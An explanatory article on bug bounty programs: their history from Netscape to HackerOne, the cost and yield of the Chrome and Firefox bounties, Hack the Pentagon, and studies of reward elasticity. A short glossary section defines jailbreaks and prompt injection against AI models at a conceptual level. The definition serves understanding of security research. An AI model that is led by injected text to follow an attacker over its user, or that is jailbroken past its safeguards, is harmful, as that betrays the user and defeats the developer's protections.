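# Bug bounty programs and crowdsourced vulnerability discovery, from software to AI models

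## What a bug bounty is and how the practice grew

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find and report security flaws in a product. The organization that makes or runs the product sets the rules and rewards, and anyone who follows the rules can take part. By 2018, according to *Bounties Mount for Bugs* in Communications of the ACM, hundreds of organizations ran such programs, including the US Department of Defense. Rewards ranged from roughly $600 to $4,000 for ordinary flaws and were as high as $250,000 for rare and severe ones. Developers of AI models have since started offering bug bounties too.

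Bug bounties uncover flaws that a developer's own staff missed. It is harder to know how much a developer can conclude from receiving few or no reports, and the answer depends on the details of the program.

### The life of a report

A researcher might notice that a web browser crashes whenever it opens a certain malformed image. The crash may be only a nuisance, or it may be caused by a *vulnerability*, a flaw that lets someone break the system's security rules, such as by running their own program on the victim's computer. To find out, the researcher tries to write an *exploit*, which is working code or a procedure that uses the vulnerability. The vulnerability is a *zero-day* as long as the browser's maker has no fix for it, usually because the maker does not know about it. The name refers to the number of days the maker has had to fix the flaw.

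Before going further, the researcher reads the program's *scope*, the list of systems, flaw types and methods for which it accepts reports. A bounty on the browser may exclude the company's payroll website, and many programs prohibit tricking employees. Scope keeps testers away from fragile systems and limits spending, but Katie Moussouris, who started Microsoft's bounties, points out in Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports* that no attacker has ever respected a scope restriction. The rules often include a *safe harbor*, a promise not to take legal action or close accounts over good-faith testing that follows the rules.

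The report then goes to *triage*, where someone checks whether it is real, new and serious. Aaron Portnoy did this work from 2006 at the Zero Day Initiative, a program that buys flaws in other companies' software. In *Lawyers, Bugs, and Money*, the first part of Duo's oral history of bounties, he said that for each submission he had to install the software, trace the fault to its root cause, confirm that an attacker could exploit it and suggest a price while the researcher waited for an answer.

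If someone else reported the same flaw first, the new report is a *duplicate*, which is valid but usually unpaid. Duplicates are less rare than they sound. Pedram Amini, a founding member of two flaw-buying programs, told Duo about three researchers in different parts of the world who submitted the same bug at around the same time, each having found it in a different way. He saw this as a justification for buying flaws, because if people searching separately keep finding the same bugs, an honest report will sometimes ruin an exploit that someone else was keeping secret.

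Companies usually base the size of a bounty on the severity of the flaw. The usual measure is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public formula that turns answers to a fixed set of questions into a number from 0 to 10. An analyst records whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether the attack needs an account or a click from the victim, and how badly it damages the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and services. A score of 9.0 or more counts as critical. A browser flaw that gives an attacker control of the computer after one visit to a web page scores close to 9. The basic score ignores how many people use the product and whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, and many companies use their own scales.

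Payment may come before or after the repair. Publication normally comes last, because under *coordinated disclosure* the researcher tells the maker first and publishes only after a fix or an agreed delay. Companies' publication terms vary widely. Chris Evans, then security lead for Google's Chrome browser, said in *Uprising in the Valley*, the second part of Duo's oral history, that Google put no restrictions on publication, credited finders in its release notes and paid extra for a good write-up or a ready-made patch. The drone maker DJI was more restrictive with Kevin Finisterre, who had found exposed keys to its customers' flight logs and identity documents. DJI agreed that the finding could earn $30,000 but attached nondisclosure terms, and Finisterre turned the money down. He told Communications of the ACM that the company had also raised the possibility that his access to its servers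 broke US computer-crime law.

### Who pays for finding nothing

Makers have other ways to look for flaws. A *vulnerability disclosure policy* is a published promise to accept reports, with or without payment. The table covers only the unpaid kind. In a *penetration test*, a hired firm attacks a system for an agreed period and reports what it finds. An internal *red team* is a group of employees who act as attackers.

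| Arrangement | Who searches | What the payment is for | Who bears the cost if nothing turns up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure policy | Any outsider | Nothing, or public thanks | The outsider |
| Bug bounty | Any outsider within the rules | Each new, qualifying flaw | The outsider |
| Penetration test | A hired firm | The firm's time and its report | The client |
| Internal red team | Employees | A salary | The employer |

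Facebook tried three ways of finding vulnerabilities in quick succession. Alex Rice, who worked on security there and later co-founded the bounty platform HackerOne, told Duo that the company first published a disclosure policy, which brought in a fair number of reports. It then commissioned a new penetration test every week for a year, and the 52 tests found about 80 vulnerabilities. In 2011 it opened a bounty program on a Friday and had about 300 confirmed vulnerabilities by Monday morning.

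The comparison calls for caution because Rice has since made his living from bounties, gave no breakdown by severity, and was recalling events from about ten years earlier. An opening weekend also brings in flaws that outsiders had already noticed but not reported. But Facebook was already accepting unpaid reports, and specialists had been attacking the site every week, so the 300 flaws are hard to dismiss. Money and publicity evidently attracted people whom the unpaid reporting policy and the specialists' contracts had not.

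That reach comes partly at the hunters' expense. Ellis and Stevens interviewed hackers who take part in bounties for *Bounty Everything*, a study published by the research institute Data & Society in 2022, and described the work as piecework. Companies pay per bug, on terms that vary widely between companies, and the hunters lack the job security and access that a company's own security staff have. Ellis and Stevens argue that a badly designed program can even keep software quality low, because it lets a company ship unfinished products quickly and rely on workers without job security to catch the flaws.

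When a bounty draws no reports, the maker also may not know who looked for flaws, for how long or in which parts of the product, since hunters who find nothing have no reason to say they looked. A client who commissions a penetration test knows all of this even if the testers find nothing.

### From prizes to a market

Rewarding people who find mistakes is older than computer security as a profession. Evans used to begin his talks on Google's bounties with the example of Donald Knuth, a computer scientist who sent checks to readers who found errors in his books. In 1983 a Silicon Valley startup, Hunter & Ready, offered a Volkswagen Beetle to anyone who found a bug in its VRTX operating system. (Some accounts give 1981, but Communications of the ACM reproduces part of the advertisement and dates it to 1983.) The offer covered faults of any kind, and it was mainly a boast that VRTX had none.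 The company told readers not to feel bad if they had no Beetle in their driveway a year later.

Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, was the first well-known company to offer cash specifically for security flaws. In September 1995, Ian Goldberg and David Wagner revealed a way to break the browser's encryption in 25 seconds. Within days, a Berkeley internet provider offered a reward for exposing flaws in software that its makers advertised as secure (sameer, 1995, *Community ConneXion Offers Reward for Exposing Encryption Flaws*). Netscape launched its own "Bugs Bounty" on October 10. The timing suggests a connection, but the company's spokeswoman told the Associated Press that the aim was to find loopholes early so that the finished product would be solid (*Bag A Bad Bug For Bucks*).

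The rules of Netscape's bug bounty survive because a critic, Alice de 'nonymous, copied them line by line to mock them in *Bugs Bounty* (1995), a post to the Cypherpunks mailing list. Netscape promised $1,000 for a security bug if nobody had found it before, the company could reproduce it, and the company considered it severe. A lesser security bug earned an item from the company store, and finders of other serious bugs entered a draw for 50 mugs and 50 polo shirts. The critic calculated that the top prize equaled about 16.5 Netscape shares, and complained that the company claimed ownership of every entry but did not promise to answer every question. The contest covered test software and closed when the final version shipped. Later bounties also required flaws to be new and reproducible, and let the maker decide how severe they were.

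The next buyers were third parties. In 2002 iDefense, a security intelligence firm, began buying flaws from outside researchers, reporting them to the software's makers and giving its own subscribers early warning. Sources disagree on the month. In *Cash for Code* (2003), James, who helped set up the program, puts the announcement in August. A University of Fribourg archive entry, *iDEFENSE develop its bug bounty called "Vulnerability Contributor Program" (VCP)*, gives October 21. Amini, whom the firm hired to check submissions, recalled that many early ones were jokes mocking the firm, and that it paid for some anyway to show that the money was real.

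On August 2, 2004, Mozilla, the nonprofit successor to Netscape's browser project, revived the practice of software makers paying for reports of flaws in their own products. It offered a flat $500 for each bug its staff judged critical (Mozilla, *Program harnesses power of the open source community to identify security vulnerabilities*, 2004). Linspire, a Linux company, and the entrepreneur Mark Shuttleworth provided the seed money, and Shuttleworth also offered to match the first $5,000 in public donations. In July 2005 TippingPoint, a division of the network company 3Com, set up the Zero Day Initiative, a better-funded competitor to iDefense that also bought flaws. iDefense immediately doubled its prices, as Naraine (2005) reported in *Price War*.

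### Why makers who had threatened researchers began to pay

During the same years, researchers who came forward could face legal action instead of getting paid. Cybereason's *Why aren't there more bug bounty programs?* recounts how Cisco, the network equipment maker, and the security company ISS sued Mike Lynn after he described a flaw at a conference. Dragos Ruiu, who founded the CanSecWest security conference, told Duo that he once sent Apple an advance copy of a talk about its vulnerabilities, and Apple's lawyers sent the speaker a cease-and-desist letter in response. Ruiu retaliated with a public contest to break into a MacBook, which became Pwn2Own, the best-known exploit contest.

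Researchers first used publicity of this kind to put pressure on companies. According to Hack Curio's *Anti Security*, hackers in the 1990s and early 2000s shamed software companies into fixing their products. *The regimes of ethical hacking* (2025), a historical study, traces the shift from publishing everything to coordinated disclosure and then to a market for bounties. It finds that hackers and companies both shaped the result, and rejects the idea that companies simply co-opted the hackers.

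Researchers had less success withholding bugs. At CanSecWest in March 2009, Dino Dai Zovi and Alex Sotirov held up a cardboard sign reading "No More Free Bugs" while Charlie Miller made the case at the microphone. According to SC Magazine's *Software bug researchers hunt green*, a researcher at that time could give a flaw to the software's maker and hope for credit, or sell it to a program that bought flaws. In *No more free bugs (and WOOT)*, Miller (2009) urged colleagues to stop giving their work away. In a follow-up, Miller (2009) asked whether software makers would pay, or even care, if nobody reported a bug for a year, and proposed that the large ones contribute to a common fund.

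Miller got something close to his experiment when many researchers stopped reporting bugs, as he later told Duo. After about nine months, he concluded that the companies were delighted, because fewer reports led to fewer patches, which made the software look safer to customers who had no other way to judge it. Miller knew from his own experience that the flaws were still there. He had once prepared two exploits for Apple's Safari browser, learned that the contest rules allowed him only one win, and saved the other. It still worked a year later, and he used it to win the next contest.

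Stronger pressure came from other buyers. By 2009, buying programs had given bugs a clear market value, Miller said in Threatpost's *No more free bugs for software vendors*. Governments and their contractors were also entering the trade. In *The Vulnerabilities Market and the Future of Security*, Schneier listed startups and large defense companies that sold zero-day exploits, and judged that the market had matured within a few years. Lucas Adamski, a director of security engineering at Mozilla, recalled colleagues asking why the project should pay for bugs when it did not pay volunteers for new features. He answered that there was no black market for features. Mozilla could not match the highest underground prices, but those buyers wanted a finished exploit and exclusive use of it. A researcher who sold to Mozilla would earn less, but could do less work and keep a clear conscience.

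Google joined in 2010, first with its browser. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* records that in November it published a policy for its public web services. Evans believed this was the first major program to cover live websites, where a careless tester could disturb real users. Offering a bounty also helped by settling much of the legal trouble. Dai Zovi reasoned that an unsolicited report looks like a threat, whereas a company that publishes an offer has asked for the reports it receives, with a form of contract behind them.

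Microsoft started paying for vulnerabilities later than Google. In 2008 one of its executives said publicly that the company would never pay for vulnerability information as long as he worked there. Moussouris, who had to argue against him from a junior position, told Duo how the company gradually changed its position. Google began to pay for Windows flaws itself, $5,000 in one case, because attackers could combine them with flaws in Chrome. She won approval for a $200,000 prize for new defensive techniques by pointing out that marketing spent more than $100,000 on a single conference party. In June 2013 Microsoft launched its first bounties, offering up to $100,000 for a new technique that defeated Windows' built-in protections. It did not yet offer to pay for ordinary Windows flaws, and Moussouris feared that paying for one common type alone would bankrupt the program.

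Around 2012, Casey Ellis, an Australian security entrepreneur, kept hearing the same worries from clients at smaller companies. They did not trust hackers, could not handle messages from so many strangers online, might not manage to fix every flaw, and did not know how to pay someone in a country like Uzbekistan. These worries led him to register the name Bugcrowd. HackerOne began at about the same time, when Rice joined three Dutch testers who had found a flaw in each of 100 Silicon Valley companies but had struggled to get most of them to listen. Both firms run bounties for other organizations.

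### Terms for AI models

Bounties on AI models involve several more terms. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, learns to produce text by training on large amounts of it, and some of what it could produce would help people do harm. A *safeguard* is any measure that stops a model from giving such help. Safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring accounts, and adding *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that block inputs or outputs they judge harmful. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a whole class of harmful requests. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker plants text in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. Users carry out jailbreaks themselves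 but are usually the victims of prompt injections.

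## Firefox and Chrome: what browser bounties cost and find

Web browser bounty programs have the longest public record of results. Mozilla and Google both keep issue trackers that let outsiders count security reports, work out who sent them and see how long the repairs took. These records are enough to test the common claim that bounties find flaws more cheaply than a company's own engineers do.

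### The price of 501 Chrome bounties

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) compared about three years of the two programs. Google had spent around $580,000 on 501 Chrome bounties. Mozilla had spent $570,000 on far fewer Firefox bounties, according to SiliconANGLE's *Vulnerability Rewards Programs Pay Greater Economic Rewards than Hiring Full-Time Researchers* (2013). SecurityWeek reported that the study found such programs to be between two and hundreds of times more cost-effective than hiring expert security researchers.

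Google got more bugs for its money, partly because of how it paid. Mozilla still paid a flat sum, while Google paid small sums for most flaws and much larger ones for exceptional reports, averaging about $1,160. The few large rewards attract researchers who will mostly earn small ones. But Finifter and colleagues found far more critical flaws in Firefox than in Chrome, which they attributed to a difference in the browsers' architecture. At the time, Chrome ran web pages inside a *sandbox*, a barrier that keeps a hijacked part of the browser away from the rest of the computer, and Firefox did not. A flaw that gave an attacker the whole machine in Firefox might have given much less in Chrome, so Google's lower price per bug does not show that it got better value.

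A rough calculation with an invented salary shows why bounties had an advantage over employees. Suppose a security engineer cost $150,000 a year, including benefits. Google's Chrome bounties cost about $193,000 a year, enough to pay 1.3 such engineers. To match the bounties, those engineers would have had to find 167 qualifying flaws a year, or about 130 each. That is more than one every two working days, a rate few people could sustain in a mature browser.

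The comparison leaves out triage and repair. Repair makes little difference, because Google has to fix a flaw whoever finds it. Triage matters more, because employees usually check their findings before handing them over, while outsiders also send reports that turn out to be wrong, trivial or already known. Chrome's security team says in Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) that checking a report by hand took from 5 to 30 minutes or more.

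Suppose that ten reports arrived for every one that earned a bounty, and that each took half an hour to triage. The 501 bounties would have required about 2,500 hours of triage. At the imaginary engineer's rate of $75 an hour, that adds roughly $190,000, or a third of what Google paid in rewards. With a hundred reports per bounty, triage would cost $1.9 million, more than three times the rewards. The bounty's cost advantage therefore depends heavily on how many bad reports it attracts, which the totals paid to successful hunters don't show.

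It is also odd to price an engineer only by flaws found, since employees also design defenses and keep some flaws out of the code. Part of the saving comes from unpaid work by hunters who found nothing. Sridhar and Ng (2021) reached a similarly favorable conclusion about cost, using a large set of private HackerOne data and statistical methods meant to separate causation from correlation, but Ng worked for HackerOne, which has an interest in the result.

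### Whether outsiders find different flaws

Even a small bounty is poor value if the company's own staff would soon have found the flaw. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, looked for evidence on this in the issue trackers of Firefox and of Chromium, the open-source project that supplies most of Chrome's code. They collected 25,358 valid security reports on Chromium from 2008 to 2022 and 6,066 on Firefox from 2012 to 2022, then sorted them by whether the reporter worked for the browser's maker. Outsiders sent 48% of the Chromium reports and 30% of the Firefox ones.

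For both browsers, internal and outside reports differed significantly by type of flaw, severity, affected component, programming language and release. The most common flaw in Google's internal reports was a memory buffer error, in which the program reads or writes past the end of the space set aside for some data. Outsiders most often reported the use of memory that the program had already freed. Their reports were also more likely to concern critical flaws.

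With thousands of reports, even small differences between outsiders' and internal reports will be statistically significant, so the size of the differences matters more. One large difference is that about 79% of outsiders' Chromium reports concerned stable releases, the versions that ordinary people use, compared with 50% of internal reports. Some of that gap must arise because employees test code before it ships. The pattern fits the view that outsiders complement a company's staff, but it can't establish that the staff would have missed any particular flaw.

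Atefi and colleagues got closer to answering that question by counting how often a second person independently reported a flaw that was already in the tracker, which they call rediscovery. Pedram Amini argued for buying flaws on the grounds that people searching separately find the same ones, and these counts measure how often that happens.

| | Chromium, stable | Chromium, development | Firefox, stable | Firefox, development |
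|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws that someone else also reported | 8.6% | 4.3% | 9.3% | 12.4% |
| Outside reporters | 1,297 | 198 | 413 | 285 |
| Average days from first report to fix | 81 | 12 | 74 | 103 |

In the Chromium columns, flaws in stable releases seem to have been harder to find than those in development releases, even though people rediscovered them twice as often. The stable releases had about 6.5 times as many outside reporters, and each flaw stayed open about 6.5 times as long, so rediscoveries should have more than doubled if the flaws were equally easy to find. Atefi and colleagues conclude that testers remove many of the easy flaws during development. The Firefox figures support this less clearly, because flaws in its development releases also stayed open longer.

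These rates are much lower than the chance that a hunter's valid report is a duplicate. Duplicates made up about 15% of valid Chromium reports and 21% of Firefox's, partly because one obvious flaw can attract several reports. Finifter and colleagues had earlier estimated a rediscovery rate of around 4.6% for Chromium, using far less data. All of these figures probably understate how often people find the same flaw, because rediscoveries are no longer counted once a flaw is fixed, and attackers don't report the flaws they find.

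The significance of a 9% rediscovery rate is disputed. Some researchers have argued that if a flaw is unlikely to be found twice, buying it does little for security, because attackers probably wouldn't have found it either, and publishing the fix may draw their attention to it. The same low rate can also support the opposite view, that outsiders are reporting flaws that would otherwise have stayed in the product for years. Which view is right depends on who else is searching, and a tracker of honest reports is poor evidence of that, but 9% of several thousand flaws is still too many to dismiss.

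Rediscoveries cluster in the first days after the first report and then become rare, with a long tail. There seems to be a limited supply of flaws that several people can find quickly, alongside others that may stay hidden for a very long time. In early 2026, an AI system at Google found a flaw that let a hijacked web page process trick Chrome into reading files on the user's computer. According to the company, the flaw had been in the code for more than 13 years, a period in which Google was paying outsiders to look for such flaws. When reports on a product become rare, the easy flaws may be gone while many hard ones remain.

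Atefi and colleagues also identified 37 Chromium flaws and 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had actually used. All 37 Chromium flaws affected stable releases, as expected, since those are the versions most people use. Of the Firefox flaws, 62.5% were critical, compared with about 26% of those reported by outsiders. The exploited Firefox flaws most often affected XPConnect, a component that outsiders rarely reported on. Atefi and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers are small, but the differences suggest that bounty hunters and attackers don't always look in the same places. Bounty programs could respond by paying more for the kinds of flaws that attackers want.

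### What a higher reward brings in

In July 2024, Google raised rewards in the bounty program that covers its websites and cloud services, but not Chrome. The maximum for the most sensitive products rose from $31,337 to $101,010. Rewards in that program had barely changed since 2013. Across all its bounty programs, Google paid 632 researchers from 68 countries in 2023. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Google, used the company's private records to study what happened after the increase.

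They counted 957 distinct vulnerabilities, reported by 487 people between January 2023 and December 2024. For comparison, they used two Google programs that had not changed their rewards, one for abuse of its services and one for open-source software. They excluded flaws found through special grants and live events, because those have their own incentives. In the program that raised its rewards, the monthly average rose from 35.4 vulnerabilities to 48.3. In the comparison programs, it rose from 14.9 to 16.5, which could be due to chance.

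Economists measure this kind of response with the *elasticity of supply*, which is the percentage change in the quantity supplied divided by the percentage change in price. Here the number of flaws reported rose by 36.6%, while the average payment per flaw rose by 177%, from $1,507 to $4,175. The elasticity is 36.6 ÷ 177, or about 0.21, so doubling the average payment would bring in only about a fifth more reported flaws.

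Low elasticity makes extra flaws expensive, because a company that raises its bounties also pays more for the reports it would have received anyway. Multiplying the average number of vulnerabilities per month by the average payment puts Google's spending at about $53,000 a month before the change and $202,000 after it. Google therefore spent an extra $148,000 a month for 13 more vulnerabilities, or about $11,500 for each additional one, compared with an average payment of about $4,200.

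That looks like a better bargain because many of the additional flaws were more valuable than the old ones. Google sorts its products into tiers by how much damage a flaw could do, and the number of flaws found in Tier 0, the most sensitive tier, rose from one every three months to more than three a month. Reports that reviewers marked as exceptionally good rose from 1.5 a month to 5.7. For Tier 0, the number of flaws rose by 900% and the average payment by 124%, which gives an elasticity of about 7.2. Wang and colleagues suggest that hunters were already finding nearly all the easy flaws they could, but could still shift effort to the hard ones.

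The Tier 0 result rests on very few cases. Researchers found six flaws in the year and a half before the change and twenty in the six months after it, and the 95% confidence interval for the elasticity runs from 2.2 to 32.4. The result also depends on how one defines a valuable flaw. If valuable flaws are those that reviewers rated high or critical in severity, the elasticity falls to 0.26, barely above the figure for all flaws.

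Other results in the study are less certain. Wang and colleagues fitted one trend line to the months before July 2024 and another to the months after, and looked for a sudden jump or a steeper slope. For all flaws together, both estimates were positive but not statistically significant, perhaps because hard flaws take months to find and the data covered only six months of higher rewards. In October 2024, Google launched a separate cloud program with its own publicity. When the team excluded cloud flaws, the rise in the total disappeared, but the rise in Tier 0 and exceptionally good reports remained.

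The price side is also uncertain. Average payments in the comparison programs rose by 76% without any change to their price lists, so the average payment can move for reasons unrelated to the posted reward. The elasticity of 0.21 is best treated as a rough estimate. There is better evidence that higher top rewards shifted the mix of reports toward the flaws Google most wanted to hear about.

Both established hunters and newcomers contributed to that shift. People who had taken part before the change found more Tier 0 flaws and wrote more exceptional reports after it, but did not find more flaws overall, so they appear to have moved their effort to better-paid targets. Newcomers supplied much of the rise in the total because a small group of highly productive people joined. The number of newcomers hardly grew, and most still never found a valid flaw. A company competing with other bounties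 gains more from attracting a few highly productive hunters than from attracting many beginners, who mainly add to the triage queue.

Wang and colleagues leave open whether Google's own engineers would eventually have found the same valuable flaws. They also report that Tier 0 finds declined later in 2025, possibly because hunters had already found the more accessible flaws, but by then AI tools and new bounties elsewhere had made the cause hard to identify.

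### Paying for what machines miss

Google raised the rewards in Chrome's bounty program on August 28, 2024, according to its *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ*. The reward for bypassing MiraclePtr, a defense against the misuse of freed memory, rose from $100,115 to $250,128, SecurityWeek reported. Looben Yang received $43,000 for a single critical Chrome vulnerability (SecurityWeek, *Critical Chrome Vulnerability Earns Researcher $43,000*).

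Google had long tried not to pay for flaws that it would find anyway. Under the pre-2026 *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, a flaw in code less than about a week old was unlikely to earn anything, because Google's own fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of strange inputs and watch for crashes, had often found it too. This rule is in some tension with the advice of Atefi and colleagues, who wanted bounties to steer outsiders toward development releases, though both are attempts to spend money where outsiders add most.

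By March 2026, Chrome's team had already received more bug reports that year than in all of 2025. The team was also running language models over its own code, and in two releases, Chrome 149 and 150, it fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than in the previous 23 releases combined. Google does not say how many of these bugs were serious, how old they were, or how many were reported by outsiders, so the total doesn't show how many bugs the bounty program had missed. It does suggest that after 16 years of bounties, Chrome still had far more flaws than the earlier rate of reports had indicated.

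In April Google cut its Chrome rewards, some by 90%, and set the basic payment at $500. It kept a top reward of $250,000 for a full-chain exploit, which links several flaws so that a web page can take control of the computer (*SecurityWeek's Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*). The company asked for short reports with proof, and later said it wanted submissions that added to what its own tools were finding.

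Android's top rewards, by contrast, increased. Google offered up to $1.5 million for an attack that takes over the Titan M2 security chip in its Pixel phones without any action by the owner and survives a restart, or up to $750,000 if it does not. Google said in its announcement, quoted by TechRadar, that it was favoring categories that "remain more challenging for automated AI tooling to find." It also stopped rewarding most flaws in parts of the Linux kernel that it does not maintain, unless the report contained concrete proof. Despite the smaller individual payments for Chrome, Google expected its total spending on rewards to rise in 2026, according to Fixed Intel's copy of the SecurityWeek article.

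The effect on routine payments was clear by August. In that month's Chrome release notes, Google (2026) listed payments of $1,000 and $500 for two high-severity flaws reported by outsiders, along with several critical flaws found by its own staff or tools. Yang's $43,000 was for a critical flaw, so the amounts are not directly comparable, but a hunter deciding where to spend the next month would notice the difference.

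Google soon reversed part of the cut (Kovacs, *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts*, October 13, 2026). It quadrupled the basic reward for memory flaws to $2,000 and offered as much as $20,000 for the most dangerous ones and for other serious escapes from the sandbox. The new rewards also apply to reports sent after April 30 that Google has not yet evaluated (Help Net Security, *Google quadruples Chrome bug bounty base pay*, 2026). The company brought back a $2,000 bonus for outsiders who contribute new fuzzers, which improve its automated search for bugs. Meanwhile, Google closed its open-source program to new reports of product flaws because most of the automated submissions it received were invalid (TechRadar, *Google benches open source bug bounty program*).

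Two days after Kovacs's report, Cubbins (2026) reported in *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit* that Google had awarded the security company XBOW $250,000, a payment at the top of the Chrome scale, for a full-chain exploit. XBOW's researchers had built the exploit in six days with the help of an OpenAI model. Google had left the reward for this kind of work unchanged in April, when it cut rewards for simpler finds.

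## Hack the Pentagon and the bounty platforms

Google and Mozilla run their bounties with their own engineers. Many other organizations hire a platform, a company such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd that recruits hackers, checks their reports and pays them. The US Department of Defense hired one in 2016 for Hack the Pentagon, the federal government's first bug bounty. Officials published the rules, the cost and the results, so outsiders can judge fairly well what the department got for its money.

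### The 2016 trial

The trial ran from April 18 to May 12, 2016. It was open only to "US persons", broadly citizens and permanent residents, according to *“Hack the Pentagon” Cybersecurity Initiative* (2016), a notice in the US Navy magazine CHIPS. People on the Treasury's sanctions list could not enter. Hackers who submitted a qualifying report also had to pass a basic criminal background check or give up the payment. The Washington Times (2016) reported that this condition drew criticism as soon as registration opened.

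Hack the Pentagon covered defense.gov and four other public websites, which mostly carried the Department of Defense's news, pictures and broadcasting. Critical systems used for military missions were out of scope. The department's *“Hack the Pentagon” Fact Sheet* (2016) says that 1,410 people took part and sent 1,189 reports, the first arriving 13 minutes after the start. After triage, 138 of the reports, about one in nine, were found to be valid and unique.

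The contract cost $150,000. About half of that went to the hackers, who earned an average of roughly $540 per valid flaw. One participant earned $15,000 for a series of flaws, according to Claims Journal (2016).

The department liked to compare the bounty with hiring a firm. *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites*, a report by USDS, the White House technology team that helped run the trial, put the cost at under $1,100 per flaw and estimated that a similar outside audit would have cost $1 million. It also said that earlier penetration tests had missed all 138 flaws. Ash Carter, then Secretary of Defense, gave a similar estimate in an article republished by the Belfer Center, and said that the bounty had let his own specialists spend more time fixing flaws than looking for them.

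Neither account shows how the department arrived at $1 million. The $150,000 also excludes a good deal of government work. The department kept a repair team on standby, held daily calls and had its lawyers settle questions about payments and background checks. The official accounts also don't give the number of serious flaws among the 138. The best evidence for the bounty is that it found flaws paid testers had missed, which would count in its favor even if the true saving was much smaller.

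### From public websites to internal systems

Later that year the department signed two contracts, one with HackerOne for public websites and one with Synack, a platform that vets its hackers, for sensitive internal systems. Under the HackerOne contract, 371 people registered for Hack the Army and reported 118 new flaws in recruiting websites. An attacker could have combined some of these flaws to cause a serious breach, according to USDS's *Hack the Pentagon* (2017).

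Synack's first test began in January 2017, on a system that moves files between sensitive networks. Eighty vetted researchers logged more than 2,500 hours, about 31 hours each, and found several extremely critical flaws. The department could see from the logged hours how much searching had gone into the result, as it could with a penetration test but not with an open bounty.

In November 2016 the department also introduced an unpaid disclosure policy that let anyone in the world report flaws in its public websites. According to USDS's *Hacking the Pentagon*, the policy soon brought in nearly 3,000 reports from more than 600 people, including more than 100 reports of high or critical vulnerabilities. By then the department's bounties had uncovered more than 400 unique flaws. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because the first includes reports of every quality and the policy covered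 far more websites. But the department was getting a useful number of serious reports without paying for them, which was possible only after it had promised not to treat the senders as criminals.

In October 2018 the Department of Defense gave Bugcrowd, HackerOne and Synack contracts for year-long assessments of its most valuable systems (Doubleday, *Pentagon awards contracts to unleash more white-hat hackers on DOD's 'high-value assets'*, 2018). The program now included hardware and physical systems (FedTech, *DOD Expands ‘Hack the Pentagon’ to Include Hardware, Physical Systems*, 2018). By 2022 the department had run over 40 bounties. In *Hack the Pentagon & Bug Bounty 101* (2022), the Defense Digital Service offered its colleagues tests of internal networks, building controls and equipment that hackers had to examine in person, such as the F-15 fighter.

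It also told them to expect to pay $250,000 to $800,000 per bounty. The upper figure is not far below the $1 million that the department had once compared with the $150,000 cost of its trial. The later targets were harder and more sensitive, so the increase doesn't show that the platforms had become poor value. But the later bounties may not have brought the same savings as the first trial.

### What the platforms sell

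In 2016 some hackers feared that the Pentagon would use their registrations to build a database of them. Dealing with a third party eased that fear, according to USDS, and HackerOne already had a good reputation among hackers. HackerOne also sorted the reports, paid the rewards and hired the firm that ran the background checks. At half an hour per report, sorting alone would have taken about 600 hours.

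The platforms benefit hackers too. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked 159 hunters to rate platform features and interviewed 24 hunters. Easy payment was rated highest, followed by easy reporting. Hunters in many countries liked being able to choose a currency, and some liked being able to follow all their reports in one place. Triage by the platform's staff was rated lowest, although some interviewees preferred it to dealing with a company that had little experience with hackers.

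Customers choose between public programs, which anyone can join, and private ones, which require an invitation. *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) reports that 79% of HackerOne's programs were private when the company last gave figures. Public programs attracted 3.5 times as many hackers on average but about ten times as many invalid reports. In one of the study's regressions, a public program received only about one more valid report a month than a comparable private one. That is a small gain for a company without the staff to read the invalid reports. Most HackerOne customers start with a private program and open it to the public later, if at all.

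By its own count, HackerOne passed $100 million in total bounties in May 2020. In 2025 it said that its customers had paid $81 million in the previous 12 months alone, through about 1,950 programs. The 100 largest programs paid $51 million of that. The others paid about $16,000 each on average, which would cover only a few weeks of a security engineer's time.

### Why finds fall after launch

In *What Was It Like To Hack the Pentagon?*, Mickos, then HackerOne's chief executive, wrote that more hackers find more bugs and that the Pentagon had understood this all along. The claim suits HackerOne, which sells access to hackers, but independent research gives it some support.

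Zhao and colleagues (2015) studied public data from HackerOne and Wooyun, a Chinese platform that has since closed. As Sridhar and Ng summarize their results, many programs received fewer reports over time, and programs that paid more tended to receive more. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) measured the decline in 35 public HackerOne programs. Rewarded finds fell roughly in proportion to 1/*t*^0.4, where *t* is the time since launch. On that curve, a program gets about 40% as many finds in its tenth week as in its first, and about 21% as many after a year. Individual programs varied, and Twitter's finds stayed almost constant.

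Part of the decline comes from hunters moving elsewhere. Maillart and colleagues estimated a hunter's expected payoff by multiplying the chance of reaching a given number of finds, *k*, by the total reward for that many. Within one program, the chance fell as *k*^−1.85 while the reward grew as *k*^1.40, so the expected payoff fell as *k*^−0.45. At the tenth find, it was about 35% of its value at the first. Across all programs together, the expected payoff rose slowly, as *k*^0.19. So a hunter who has found a few flaws in one product usually does better by trying another.

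New hunters, however, kept finding flaws. The number of flaws found in a program grew as the number of hunters to the power of 1.10, so a program with twice as many hunters had about 2.1 times as many finds. Maillart and colleagues attribute this to differences in skill and habit. Each person tests software in a particular way, finds the flaws that this exposes, and then begins to find fewer. They advise companies to spend more on recruiting newcomers than on keeping successful hunters.

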